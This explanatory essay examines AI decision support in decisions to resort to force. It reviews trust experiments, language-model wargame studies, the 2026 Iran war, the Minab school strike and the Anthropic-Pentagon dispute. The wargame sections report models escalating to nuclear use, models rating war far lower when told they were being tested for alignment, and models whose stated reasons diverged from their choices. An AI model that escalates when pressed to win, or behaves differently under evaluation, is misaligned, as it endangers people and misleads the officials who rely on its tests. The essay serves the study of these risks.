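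Douer and Meyer tested the measure on 60 students in a simulated factory. The students judged whether a product was faulty from the height of a rectangle on a screen, while a red or green light showed the aid's classification. Each student worked with a weak aid, which classified 69% of products correctly, and a strong one, which classified 87% correctly. Half the students had a harder task, in which good and faulty products were closer in height, so that they could do no better alone than the weak aid. Everyone had 50 practice trials with each aid before the 50 that counted, and learned after every trial whether they had been right.

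The table compares the share of responsibility that would have produced the best results with the share the students took.

| Student's ability | Aid | Best share | Measured share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | Weak | 69% | 77% |
| Weak | Strong | 12% | 46% |
| Strong | Weak | 87% | 85% |
| Strong | Strong | 47% | 60% |

As the measure predicted, students contributed less when the aid was better. Weak students with the strong aid still relied on themselves far too much. They would have done better to ignore the rectangles and copy the light. Douer and Meyer attribute this to students overestimating their own ability. The result recurred in a second experiment with 30 students, where the share was 43%.

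In the second experiment, weak students also used an equally sensitive aid of the kind a cautious designer might build. It caught 99.6% of faulty products but also flagged 65% of good ones, so about half of its red lights were false alarms. Its green lights were right 99% of the time. Students handled the red lights sensibly but made too little use of the green ones. An over-sensitive warning system for war could have the same problem. Officials who had learned to doubt its alarms might also ignore the absence of an alarm, which would be good evidence that no attack was coming.

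These results are a problem for anyone who relies on human control as a safeguard. The better the aid, the less a sensible user should change its answers, so the person who formally decides may contribute very little. Holding that person solely liable would look unfair, for the same reason that Elish objected to moral crumple zones. But a law requiring officials to contribute a lot themselves could lead to worse decisions, as happened when weak students overruled the strong aid.

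A small share does not by itself excuse an official. A careful official who follows a good system can have the same share as a lazy one who follows a bad system, and a court would want to distinguish between them. A large share does not show merit either, since someone who ignored the aid and decided at random would have a share of 100%. The share is also an average over many decisions, so it cannot be calculated for a leader who makes a single decision about war. It is more useful before a crisis, when a government could test whether the officials meant to check a system ever change its conclusions.

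### Does reliance improve judgement or erode it?

Even well-calibrated trust might change the people who rely on the software. Erskine and Miller summarise three views on this from their journal issue. The philosopher Karina Vold is fairly optimistic. She argues that decision aids could improve strategic reasoning by narrowing and ranking the options and by helping commanders picture a complicated situation. They could also compensate for emotional strain and physical tiredness, which affect people in a long crisis but not software.

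Neil Renic, who studies the ethics of war, argues that relying on AI decision-support systems damages moral character. Deciding whether to go to war requires moral and political wisdom and what he calls a "tragic sensibility". He thinks leaders who depend on decision aids do not develop these qualities and become less able to ask the right questions. For example, a system might rank three ways to strike a neighbouring country when the leader should be asking whether to strike at all.

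Vold and Renic disagree partly about what a leader does with the time and effort that software saves. If an aid summarises the intelligence in ten minutes instead of three hours, the leader could use the time saved to question the case for war, or could decide sooner. Ranking options can help a tired leader concentrate, but it can also lead them to overlook options that the software never generated. Which effect is stronger probably depends on how the government uses the system.

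Officers in Lushenko's survey gave so much weight to civilian casualties that he thinks the results contradict theorists, including Renic, who say that remote warfare has weakened moral restraint. The survey shows that these officers cared about civilians when a description gave them the numbers. But Renic worries about what years of relying on software would do to a person's judgement, and a one-time survey cannot test that. There is also little direct evidence for Renic's view. Leaders have long relied on staff to summarise and rank options, so a critic could fairly ask why software would do more damage than a good briefing paper.

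Erskine and the sociologist Jenny Davis call the gradual spread of decision-support systems through a state "Borgs in the org", after the part-machine collective in *Star Trek*. They argue that this spread could change a government's structure and culture and reduce its capacity to learn. The state might then respond less to criticism from abroad and be less likely to respect international limits on the use of force.

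An institution could come to defer to AI advice habitually without anyone intending it. Suppose a ministry requires written reasons from officials who reject the software's advice, but not from those who accept it. Accepting the advice would then be easier and safer for an official's career. After several years, the ministry would have few examples of officials rightly rejecting the advice and few staff with experience of doing so, which would make the software's record look better than it is. New staff would learn to defer even if they had arrived with well-calibrated trust.

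Kahn and colleagues argue that if standing procedures require staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, the fault lies with senior officers, not with a biased operator. They suggest testing this with teams, since an experiment on separate individuals cannot detect it. Procedures could also have the opposite effect. A ministry might learn more by recording every recommendation and later comparing it with events than by relying on officials' memories. No study has yet followed a government long enough to settle the question.

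### From the laboratory to a head of government

Horowitz and Kahn chose the task of identifying aircraft from their wing shapes because fairly junior staff might do it, which made members of the public reasonable substitutes. Their results are therefore more relevant to the people who supply information for a decision about war than to the leader who makes it. They are still useful, because an error accepted by a junior analyst can spread far beyond that analyst, as the error about the Chinese ship did.

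Participants in the aircraft experiments also gave their own answer before they saw any advice, so they could compare the two. A leader often starts with a briefing that already contains the software's conclusion and may never form an independent view, which could make over-reliance more likely than it was in the experiments.

The pressures in the experiments also differed from those on real leaders. Cadets earned a bonus worth 0.1% of their course marks, and no one suffered if they were wrong. Lushenko acknowledges that his survey did not reproduce the anxiety and lack of sleep of a real crisis. Stress might lead a leader to accept the software's advice without question, or to dismiss it and trust a few familiar advisers. Politics could matter more than either tendency, because a leader who already wants a war may welcome a warning that supports it and look for faults in one that does not.

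The United States has 18 intelligence organisations, and Erskine and Miller expect that many would develop their own AI tools, which could produce competing assessments. The experiments on aircraft and rectangles gave each person one recommendation at a time, so they do not show how a president would choose between two systems that disagreed.

The largest difference between these experiments and a leader's decisions in a crisis is feedback. Douer and Meyer's students learned the result of every trial, and the weaker ones still misjudged how much to rely on the strong aid. A leader gets far less feedback. If a system gave the right advice in only 70% of crises, it would still be right in five crises in a row about 17% of the time (0.7^5), so even a leader who found out whether each piece of advice was right could finish a long career with no reason to doubt the system.

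Everyday use provides feedback, but mostly on easy cases. A system that reported "no attack" every morning would be right almost every day, even if it could not recognise an attack. Its good record might make users less alert. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found people made more automation-bias errors with aids that were consistently very accurate than with aids whose accuracy varied. Petrov's satellite system was too new to have such a record.

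Training exercises could give leaders some of the practice in using AI advice that real crises do not. But the designers of an exercise have to decide how the adversary would behave, and nobody can check their decision against real events. If they share the assumptions about the adversary built into the software, leaders will learn to trust the software more, whether or not those assumptions are true.

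## Language models in simulated crises

In the trust experiments, researchers decided in advance when the advice would be wrong. In a real crisis, officials would get whatever the software produced, so safety also depends on what language models recommend. Researchers study this with wargames, in which models play governments, and with large sets of written scenarios. The results help show whether a model favours escalation, whether its advice stays the same when the wording changes, and whether its stated reasons match its choices.

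### Twenty-one nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) set the language models Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash against one another. Each played the leader of a fictional nuclear power loosely based on the United States or the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair met six times and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

On every turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next move, announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. They moved simultaneously. The 30 possible actions ran from complete surrender, which Payne scored at −95, to all-out nuclear war at 1,000. The models received descriptions of the actions but not the scores. To imitate technical failures and miscommunication, the simulation gave nuclear-level actions a 5% to 15% chance of becoming more severe than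 the model had chosen.

Tactical nuclear weapons, meant for the battlefield, were used in 95% of the games, and 76% reached threats of strategic nuclear attack. No model chose any of the eight options for conceding or surrendering. All-out nuclear war was much rarer. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice when the accident rule made a lesser nuclear action more severe.

GPT-5.2 crossed the threshold for tactical nuclear use in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. The two sets of games used different scenarios, so Payne could not fully separate the effect of time pressure from that of other differences between the scenarios. Even so, a ministry that had tested GPT-5.2 only in crises without deadlines would probably have thought it restrained.

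### How rules, prompts and scores produce escalation

Payne's rules rewarded escalation. On each turn, the side that took the more severe action gained territory in proportion to the difference in severity, and a side with a large enough lead won the game. A model that made a concession lost territory unless its opponent conceded at least as much. Nuclear combat damaged both sides' forces, but civilian deaths did not affect who won. The rules cannot fully explain the models' behaviour, however, because GPT-5.2 played itself for 40 turns without either side going beyond nuclear signalling, such as alerts and demonstrations.

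In League and Dawson's *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (2026), models played two nuclear-armed countries with a border dispute, set their own goals and wrote their own moves. The countries avoided war, even when one side received extra tactical nuclear weapons. When League and Dawson then told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms, the game turned nuclear. They ran each version only a few times, but the new objective is the most likely cause of the change. It is less clear why their peaceful games differed from Payne's, since his models also had to choose moves from a menu instead of writing their own.

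Training text may also contribute. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, point out that published work on nuclear strategy covers threats and resolve much more than accepting defeat. Governments also exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on adversaries believing them. This explanation is compatible with League and Dawson's, since a model told to win may draw on what it learned from texts about winning.

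A prompt can increase the pressure to escalate. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) asked nine models to advise a nuclear-armed country in a board game, telling them that its leadership "expects you to WIN". A launch guaranteed victory, the opponent could not retaliate, and the prompt did not mention civilians. GPT-5.2 launched in at least 93% of runs in every version, even when its side was already winning. Claude Opus 4.6, given the same English prompt, launched only when its side was losing. These results show a difference between the models, but they are little evidence of how often either would recommend a nuclear strike to a real government.

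The scoring also affects how dangerous a model appears. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had five earlier models run eight countries for 14 simulated days. All five escalated, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. Scores ranged from −2 for a step such as opening peace talks to 60 for nuclear escalation, so it took 30 peaceful actions to offset one nuclear action. Giving a catastrophe so much weight is reasonable, but the average score alone cannot show whether a model is often mildly aggressive or occasionally disastrous.

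In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) reran a simplified version of this game with a small Mistral model. Asking the model to consider de-escalation before acting cut its average score by 57%. Lowering its temperature, which controls how random the output is, cut the score by 48%. They concluded that calls to restrict such models in national security were premature.

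Their result also suggests that a careless or hawkish user could push a model toward escalation. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) simulated a dispute over Greenland and found that prompts priming eight newer models for coercion made all of them escalate more, while prompts about norms strongly reduced escalation. A lower escalation score is not always safer, because an adviser that recommended restraint in every crisis would fail a country that was under attack. Elbaum and Panter did not measure whether the simulated countries achieved their objectives.

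### When the model only advises

Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) came closer to testing models as advisers in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*. They asked eight models what a named state should do in 151 scenarios about nuclear policy, 76 of them about escalation. Changing the state and the wording produced 9,514 prompts. Each model answered every prompt five times, giving about 380,000 responses. In the escalation scenarios, a model could recommend not escalating, or threatening or using either conventional or nuclear force.

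Every model recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2% of its escalation responses, but recommended threatening to use them in 8% to 22%. Scale AI, the company behind Defense Llama, helped build the benchmark. Its *Introducing NDM Bench* (2026) states that AI should not make nuclear decisions.

GPT-5.2 took part in all three of the studies in this table.

| Study | GPT-5.2's task | How often it used nuclear weapons or recommended using them |
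|---|---|---|
| Payne, no deadline | Lead a country | 17% of games |
| Payne, with a deadline | Lead a country | Every game |
| Touchent | Advise a country in a board game, with orders to win | 93% to 100% of answers, depending on the scenario and language |
| Jensen and colleagues | Advise a named state | Under 2% of answers about escalation |

The percentages are not directly comparable because a game contains many decisions. But they differ enough to show that whether GPT-5.2 can be described as warlike or peaceful depends on the task.

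Results for a model acting as a leader do not transfer directly to one that advises a leader. In Payne's games, a model's choice took effect without anyone's approval, whereas a person can reject an adviser's recommendation or ask for other options. That person would probably notice an absurd proposal, such as a nuclear strike on a defenceless country. They might not notice if a summary of the intelligence made an invasion seem 50% likely instead of 30%, and escalation scores would not measure that error. A model's recklessness or caution as a leader may therefore not predict whether its advice would be useful or dangerous.

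Some evidence suggests that a model's role matters. *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (2026) describes models that analysed the war with Iran as it unfolded and did not default to alarmism. Advice can also depend on what the person asking already wants. In *Getting out of the Big-Muddy* (2025), a model advised a vice-president on a business investment that had gone badly. It supported further spending in 12.6% of cases when the vice-president wanted to change course, but never when the vice-president wanted to spend more. A leader's stated preference might also affect advice about war, though not necessarily in the same direction.

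None of these studies gave the advice to a person who then had to make a decision. Jensen and colleagues left that to future research. Two exercises in November 2025 did include people. In the National Security Institute's *Playing the Adversary* (2026), the AI was the opponent, playing Russia against NATO defence attachés. The NATO Joint Warfare Centre's *From Strategy to Code* (2025) describes a wargame with teams of people and AI, but it was meant to test whether such teams were viable in wargaming. A more informative experiment would give some officials AI advice and others none, then compare their decisions.

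### The same crisis, different advice

Jensen and colleagues found that a model's five answers to an escalation prompt were identical only 43% of the time. For 24% of the prompts, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Some variation was expected, because the researchers had shuffled the order of the options and used a temperature setting that makes output fairly random. But an official who asked only once would have no sign that a second answer might be different.

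However, a consistent model can still give bad advice. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was the most consistent model on escalation, but it also recommended nuclear use most often, in 1.9% of responses.

Some changes in advice are reasonable because countries have different nuclear doctrines. Models recommended nuclear threats or nuclear use in 31% of escalation responses when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. In a smaller check, a quarter of the responses for China mentioned its policy of not using nuclear weapons first. Translating a prompt should matter much less, but when neither side was ahead in Touchent's game, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 93% of English runs and 17% of Japanese ones.

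Telling a model that it is being tested can also change its answer. In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) asked 20 newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, to play a leader considering war and rate their willingness to start it from 0 to 100. Chupilkin varied the chance of success, domestic support, civilian and military victims, and economic cost, and collected 12,800 ratings. Adding the sentence "You are tested for alignment with human values" reduced the average rating from 20.7 to 7.3, and every model's average fell.

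The sentence also changed which facts mattered most. The chance of success had the largest effect on 17 of the 20 models without the sentence, but civilian victims had the largest effect on 12 when it was included. This was mainly because the models gave less weight to success. The weight they gave to civilians did not clearly increase overall. Chupilkin does not conclude that any model was deceiving its testers. But an official reading the lower scores could easily overestimate how cautious the models would be in ordinary use.

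### Stated reasons and actual choices

Officials might trust a recommendation because the explanation sounds sensible. Payne found some connection between the models' explanations and their choices. Claude wrote about avoiding all-out nuclear war and never escalated to it. In other cases the connection was weak. Claude once wrote that it might be underestimating the risks of escalation, then threatened a strategic nuclear attack on the same turn. In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 noted that its position was getting worse but continued to act with restraint.

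Touchent also found that moral language was associated with restraint. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was already winning and reasoned in English, it launched in 1 of the 13 runs in which it used moral terms and in 11 of the 17 in which it did not. The moral reasoning may not have caused the restraint, since something else might have caused both.

An experiment that changed the language of Claude's reasoning provides stronger evidence. Given the same English prompt, Claude launched in 93% of runs when told to reason in English and 37% when told to reason in Japanese. The change therefore affected Claude's choice, but this does not show that every stated reason was accurate. Chupilkin cites earlier work in which models' explanations left out cues that had influenced their answers.

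Officials could test a model's stated reason for its advice by changing the fact that the reason depends on. If a model recommends a strike and cites the enemy's fuelled missiles as the reason, they could run the same prompt with the missiles unfuelled. If the advice stays the same, the fuel was probably not decisive. This test is easier with software than with a human adviser, who would remember the first question.

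### What newer models have changed

Earlier studies had already found aggression and inconsistency. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared language models' responses to a fictional crisis between the United States and China with those of 107 national security experts. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and their responses varied considerably with changes to the scenario. Escalation also varied between models in the 2025 Critical Foreign Policy Decisions benchmark, which tested seven models on 400 scenarios. According to Elbaum and Panter's summary, Llama 3.1 8B escalated far more than Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

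Newer models can follow a strategy over many turns. Payne's models tracked their opponents' reputations, and Claude's predictions in games without a deadline were off by an average of only 85 points on a scale of more than 1,000. This skill did not reliably produce restraint. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) summarises a 2025 study of 12 models in which better reasoning did not prevent catastrophic choices. More capable models can therefore still give unstable advice, but the researchers used different games, so their results cannot show whether models have become more or less warlike overall.

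### Do the models deliberate?

Erskine and Miller argue that language models only appear to deliberate, exercise judgement or understand what they produce. In their view, the models predict the next symbol and "always make things up", though the output sometimes happens to match reality. Erskine and Miller worry that leaders will mistake this imitation for real judgement and defer to it.

This underestimates the models of 2026. Developers begin training a model by having it predict text, but that does not limit what the model can work out to predict text well. Payne's models compared options, anticipated an opponent's response and changed their plans. If that is deliberation, the models deliberate, although not consistently. In League and Dawson's Napoleonic wargames, France invaded Russia in 1812 whatever had happened earlier in the game, which looks more like reciting history than deliberating.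 A wargame cannot show whether models deliberate if deliberation requires consciousness or moral concern.

Officials have good reason to distrust advice that changes with the language of the prompt, whether or not the model deliberates, so the safety argument does not depend on Erskine and Miller's claim. As League and Dawson note, people can study how a model's outputs depend on its inputs without deciding whether it has a mind. A model that deliberates well could be more dangerous. In Payne's games, Claude usually did what it had announced when the stakes were low, but often went further once nuclear weapons were involved.

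Even if a model could deliberate, leaders would still be responsible for acting on its advice, as they are with human advisers. Erskine and Miller's warning about deference is therefore stronger if it rests on how reliable the models are and who has authority, rather than on the claim that models cannot reason, which will be harder to defend as they improve.

### Tests as evidence of reasonable reliance

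A government that attacks a neighbour on bad advice from a model may later have to show that relying on the model was reasonable. It could use test records to show what officials knew about the model's weaknesses and what they did about them. Jensen and colleagues warn that added documents, tools and instructions can change a model's behaviour, so the tests would need to cover the system the government used. Testers should also repeat and reword the questions, and compare the model's answers when prompts mention testing with its answers when they do not.

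Passing wargame tests would not prove that a system is safe. Matlin (2026), in *Position: AI Is Not Ready for Strategic Conflicts*, argues that wargames can expose failures but cannot replace a safety case, a documented argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use. Many scenarios also have no agreed correct answer. Testers could partly get around this by writing pairs of scenarios that differ in one important detail, such as whether troops have brought the field hospitals and ammunition needed for an invasion. Good advice should change with that detail and stay the same when only the language changes.

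Test records could also count against a government. Officials who knew that their system sometimes gave both nuclear and non-nuclear advice on the same prompt could hardly claim surprise when it did so in a crisis. They might avoid testing for that reason, unless failing to test also counted against them. The records would also go out of date. Chupilkin notes that suppliers can change their models without notice, so tests from the spring might be a poor guide to the model that officials consulted in the autumn.

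## AI tools in the 2026 war against Iran

The United States relied heavily on AI tools in the war against Iran that began on 28 February 2026. Most were targeting tools, so the war provides only indirect evidence about decisions to resort to force. But unlike the wargames, it shows what happened when officials acted on a decision-support system's output.

### What the Maven Smart System does

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to find objects in drone video. Google, an early contractor, chose not to renew its contract after staff protested in 2018. The software company Palantir later built the Maven Smart System, which brings satellite pictures, drone video and intelligence reports together on one map and marks possible targets. It also helps staff match each target with a weapon and send the pair to a commander for approval. Emelia Probasco's *Building the Tech Coalition* (2024),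 a study of one US Army corps, describes about 20 people using Maven for targeting work that had occupied some 2,000 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Needing fewer staff makes the system attractive, but it also means fewer people are there to notice a mistake.

With Maven's help, US and Israeli forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to O'Connor, and 13,000 within a month. The first day's total averages one target every 86 seconds. Planners had probably prepared much of the opening list before the war, so this figure does not measure how long anyone spent on each target. Somebody still had to check the list, however. If a proper check took two hours per target (an invented figure), 1,000 targets would need 2,000 hours, or 250 eight-hour shifts.

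The US used language models from at least two companies in the campaign. The Washington Post reported in March 2026 that Palantir had built Anthropic's Claude into Maven and that US forces were using it in the campaign. The government itself disclosed the use of Grok, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI. *Trump Admin Admits to Using Grok to Bomb Iran* (Akram-Boshar, 2026) describes a federal lawsuit over a Musk data centre in which the administration said it had used Musk's AI to enable strikes. The administration was defending the data centre, so it had a reason to emphasise Grok's military value. Its statement does not establish that Grok was connected to Maven.

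These disclosures also do not show what the models did. A model that summarises a long report for an analyst has less influence than one that ranks targets, although a bad summary can also mislead. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands US forces in the Middle East, said in March that "a variety of advanced AI tools" helped leaders decide faster than the enemy could react. He gave no figure for how often the tools were wrong.

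### Did AI inform the decision to start the war?

No public evidence shows that AI informed President Trump's decision to attack Iran. Cooper's remark came after the war had begun, and the administration's statement about Grok concerned strikes. The nearest thing to evidence is the AI strategy that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced in January. *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) notes that the strategy includes decision support for everything from campaign planning to carrying out strikes. A president would normally see a campaign plan before choosing war, so software used in planning could influence that choice. But the strategy sets out only what the Pentagon wanted to do with AI, so it cannot show what Trump saw in February.

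Other explanations of the war do not depend on AI. In *Bir otopsi*, Tabatabai and Curlee blame Trump's fight with the "deep state", his term for officials he accuses of working against him. *A Point-by-Point Breakdown of Trump's Failed Iran War Objectives* (Turse, 2026) found that the war had achieved none of Trump's stated goals by June. That might suggest that a forecast was wrong, but it does not show whether the forecast came from a model, an adviser or the president.

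AI could still have influenced the decision indirectly, without recommending war. Steven Feldstein, the former US official who criticised the targeting systems, told O'Connor that leaders had confused speed and scale with victory. If they already believed this in February, an impressive targeting system could have made a war look quick and cheap. They might have correctly expected the system to find targets but wrongly assumed that hitting them would make Iran give in. By July, Cooper had reportedly told the White House that the target list was mostly exhausted, yet the fighting was still going on in late November. Feldstein's explanation is plausible, but he offers no evidence that this overconfidence affected the decision to attack.

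### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The death toll is not final. UN News' *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians* (2026) reports more than 150 deaths, including about 120 children. O'Connor reports 156, and AP's *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* says Iranian state media reported 168.

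The school stood fewer than 100 yards from a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Livingstone (2026), in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push*, cites an Amnesty International analysis of satellite images showing that the school was once inside the base's perimeter. A wall separating the school from the base appeared between 2013 and 2016, so it had been visible from above for more than nine years when the missiles struck.

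Most of what the public knows about the Pentagon's inquiry comes from unnamed people who spoke to Bloomberg and other news organisations. RT's *Probe Reveals Reason for US Bombing of Iranian Girls School* (2026), a Russian state broadcaster's summary of a June Bloomberg story, gives the most specific account. According to that account, a US intelligence analyst noticed in 2019 that a site listed as a Revolutionary Guard naval facility was an elementary school. The analyst recorded this in a digital tool that was not connected to the official database for planning strikes. The analyst's superiors missed the note, and it never reached the commanders.

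In July, the Bosnian newspaper Dnevni avaz reported in *Žurba, zastarjeli sistemi i srezan tim za zaštitu civila* (2026) that senior commanders had knowingly bypassed warnings in key databases that the intelligence was out of date, and had approved the strikes. It also mentioned haste and cuts to a civilian-protection team. In September, Bloomberg also reported outdated satellite images and excessive reliance on AI. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), a partisan newsletter's summary of the Bloomberg story, describes an AI targeting system doing work that had previously taken human analysts hours.

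If these accounts are right, the US military missed at least five chances to catch the error.

| Chance to catch the error | What reportedly happened | Did this failure involve AI? |
|---|---|---|
| Correcting the official record | The analyst's note from 2019 stayed in a separate tool | No |
| Looking at recent images | Staff used outdated satellite pictures | Not necessarily |
| Acting on the databases' warnings | Commanders bypassed them | Not necessarily |
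| Review by civilian-protection staff | The Pentagon had cut the team | No |
| Detailed review by analysts | An AI system did work that had taken analysts hours | Yes |

### What part AI played

In Erfan's headline, the Pentagon blames AI, but the article lists AI as one of several causes and cites officials describing an unpublished review. Former officials told O'Connor that the AI systems in the war had largely performed as programmed. The official database already labeled the school as a naval base, and any tool that used the database could have repeated the error. None of these accounts describes a model misidentifying the school from an image. This kind of error predates Maven. Outdated records also contributed to the American bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999.

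Using the AI system may still have contributed, by removing the check that would have caught the old error. UN investigators found that the school was clearly identifiable, so an analyst who spent a few minutes with a recent image would probably have recognised it. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that civilian casualties often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged. He said AI that simply copies existing tasks can speed up that kind of error. The most likely explanation, which only the unpublished review could confirm, is that people created the error and then relied on a faster process that gave them less opportunity to find it.

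The reports also suggest that officials trusted the AI system too much and that commanders ignored correct warnings from the databases. The second mistake is under-reliance, like that of the officer on the Vincennes who ignored the altitude on his own console. It is unclear why the commanders ignored the warnings. If the databases marked thousands of entries as old, staff may have learned to dismiss the mark, as students in Douer and Meyer's experiment learned to doubt the red lights of an over-sensitive aid. In that case, adding another warning would do little good. A rule against striking a marked target until an analyst had checked a new image would work better, though it would slow the campaign.

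Software could also have helped prevent the strike. A fairly simple program could compare every target with notes in other intelligence databases and block any target that an analyst had described as a school. The program would have needed access to the separate tool, which is mainly an integration problem. Lewis said that militaries seldom ask for features that prevent civilian harm, so suppliers do not build them.

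The UN investigators, an independent fact-finding mission that the Human Rights Council set up in 2022, concluded that the school was the intended point of impact. This rules out a stray missile or damage from an attack on the base next door, but it does not show that US commanders knew the building was a school, since they could have aimed at a building that was wrongly labelled. The mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks. Iran's foreign minister had gone further and called the strike a "calculated, phased assault". The reports of a missed note and old images count against his claim, although they come from officials on the American side.

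### Lavender in Gaza

The Israeli military had earlier used a data-driven list of targets in its war in Gaza. For *'Lavender'* (2024), an investigation for +972 Magazine and Local Call, the journalist Yuval Abraham interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers about the Lavender system. They said it scored people in Gaza on how likely they were to be militants, and that at one stage it had marked as many as 37,000. The army had checked a sample and found that the system was wrong in about 10% of cases. The officers said staff often spent only about 20 seconds on each person before authorising a strike, mainly to confirm that the target was male.

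The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants or to predict whether a person was one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources and said analysts had to examine each target independently. The dispute is partly about what to call the software, since a database can also give people scores. A rule requiring independent examination does not show how much examination analysts actually did. But the officers spoke anonymously, and outsiders have not been able to inspect the system.

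Lavender and the Minab strike illustrate different kinds of error. Lavender reportedly made uncertain inferences about people, so it would have produced some false matches even with fresh data. If 10% of 37,000 people were wrongly marked, that would be 3,700 people. In Minab, the relevant fact was visible and an analyst had already written it down, but the note was not in the right database. A better statistical model might have reduced Lavender's errors, but it would not have fixed that problem. In both accounts, the human check was too brief to catch the error.

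### Who has answered for the strike

The Pentagon has released none of its findings about Minab. Bloomberg's sources said the inquiry Cooper ordered had finished in April. In July, the Pentagon and Central Command declined to comment, saying the investigation was still under way. Both statements could be true if investigators had completed their report and senior officials were still reviewing it. O'Connor's article of 26 November described the findings as still unreleased. By contrast, the Pentagon published a long report within two months of the downing of Flight 655 in 1988, and outsiders could compare the crew's memories with the ship's data.

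Trump publicly blamed Iran early in the investigation, according to Erfan. In June he said he had seen nothing to make him believe the missile was American, although US officials had told several news organisations that the United States was involved. The White House and the State Department rejected the UN mission's report. The mission called for full compensation for victims, but its findings are not legally binding.

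Secrecy also prevents anyone outside the government from dividing responsibility fairly. If the warnings appeared on a commander's screen and he dismissed them, his conduct looks much worse than if a subordinate had removed them from the file. Investigators would also need to know whether Maven showed the date of the record. If it did not, Palantir and the officials who approved the display might share the blame. *When Intelligence Fails* (Orenstein, 2026) argues that the law of armed conflict requires the United States to learn from the strike and reform. Other governments and outside engineers have not seen the report, so they cannot learn much from it.

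Republicans lost ground in the midterm elections on 3 November, and Trump and Vice President JD Vance acknowledged that the war was probably a factor. This is a form of political accountability for the war as a whole, but an election cannot establish who ignored a warning about a school.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Meanwhile, the government was in a dispute with Anthropic, one of its AI suppliers. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the government refused any restrictions. The Pentagon then designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label that lets it keep a supplier's products out of defence work. The Next Web described these events in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026).

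Courts have disagreed about the government's actions. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that a parallel designation, made under another law, was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one. According to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the September ruling still stood in mid-November. The appeals ruling does not simply overturn the California one, because the two designations rest on different laws.

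Anthropic could not be sure how the military would use Claude after delivery, so it asked for limits in advance. The government worried that the company might alter Claude so that it no longer worked as commanders expected. That worry is reasonable, because a model that changed during an operation could endanger the people relying on it, and most voters would probably not want a company to decide which lawful operations their military may carry out.

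There is also a safety argument for Anthropic's position. A developer usually knows more than its customers about where its model fails, and it can act on that knowledge by limiting how the model is used. A government that penalises a supplier for asking for limits may make other suppliers more compliant and less willing to raise concerns, leaving it with less information about their products' weaknesses. There is no direct evidence yet that this has happened.

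A contract could partly address both concerns. The government could run a fixed version of the model on its own computers, so that the supplier could not change it without permission. This could reduce the security risk, but it could also delay repairs, because the model would keep its faults until the government accepted an update. The supplier could also list in the contract the uses for which it had not tested the model, though the list would not settle who decides whether to permit those uses.

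The rulings concern whether the government could label Anthropic a risk, not who would be responsible if Claude contributed to an unlawful strike. The scope of American suppliers' immunity is also uncertain. It would make sense for responsibility to depend on how much control each party had over the model. If a government rejected a supplier's limits and ran a fixed version of the model, it would have a weak case for blaming the supplier when a known limitation caused harm. The supplier would bear more responsibility if it could change the model at any time or had hidden a defect.

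Applying this principle to Maven would be difficult because several organisations control different parts of it. Suppose Claude accurately summarises an outdated record, Palantir's display leaves out the date, and an officer approves the strike. Anthropic could say the summary was faithful, Palantir could say the military had approved the display, and the officer could say nothing on the screen looked wrong. Each might be right, so the contracts would have to assign responsibility for checking the age of the data.

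The two limits Anthropic sought, on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, would probably not have prevented the Minab strike, because human commanders reportedly approved it. They also would not have stopped an official from asking Claude whether to go to war with Iran, because they did not cover such advice.

### From targeting to the decision to go to war

Some of the lessons from Minab apply directly to resort-to-force decisions, because the same failures can occur whether software is looking for a building or for signs of an invasion. A leader's warning system can also draw on an uncorrected database, people in a hurry can bypass a warning about the age of its data, and staff cuts can remove those who would have noticed the problem. Feldstein warned that combining so much intelligence in one system can turn a small design flaw into a large problem. The hypothetical system described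 by Assaad and Williams carries the same danger.

An error rate for systems that advise leaders cannot be calculated from the war, and neither can one for Maven. The monitoring group Airwars tracked about 300 incidents of civilian harm in Iran, but told Bloomberg that it was difficult to establish whether the United States or Israel was responsible for each. Some incidents may have involved no AI, and others may have killed civilians near a correctly identified military target. Even with full data, a targeting error rate would reveal little about the reliability of advice on war. A photograph can often show whether a building is a school, but no photograph could show whether a government will attack if it has not yet decided.

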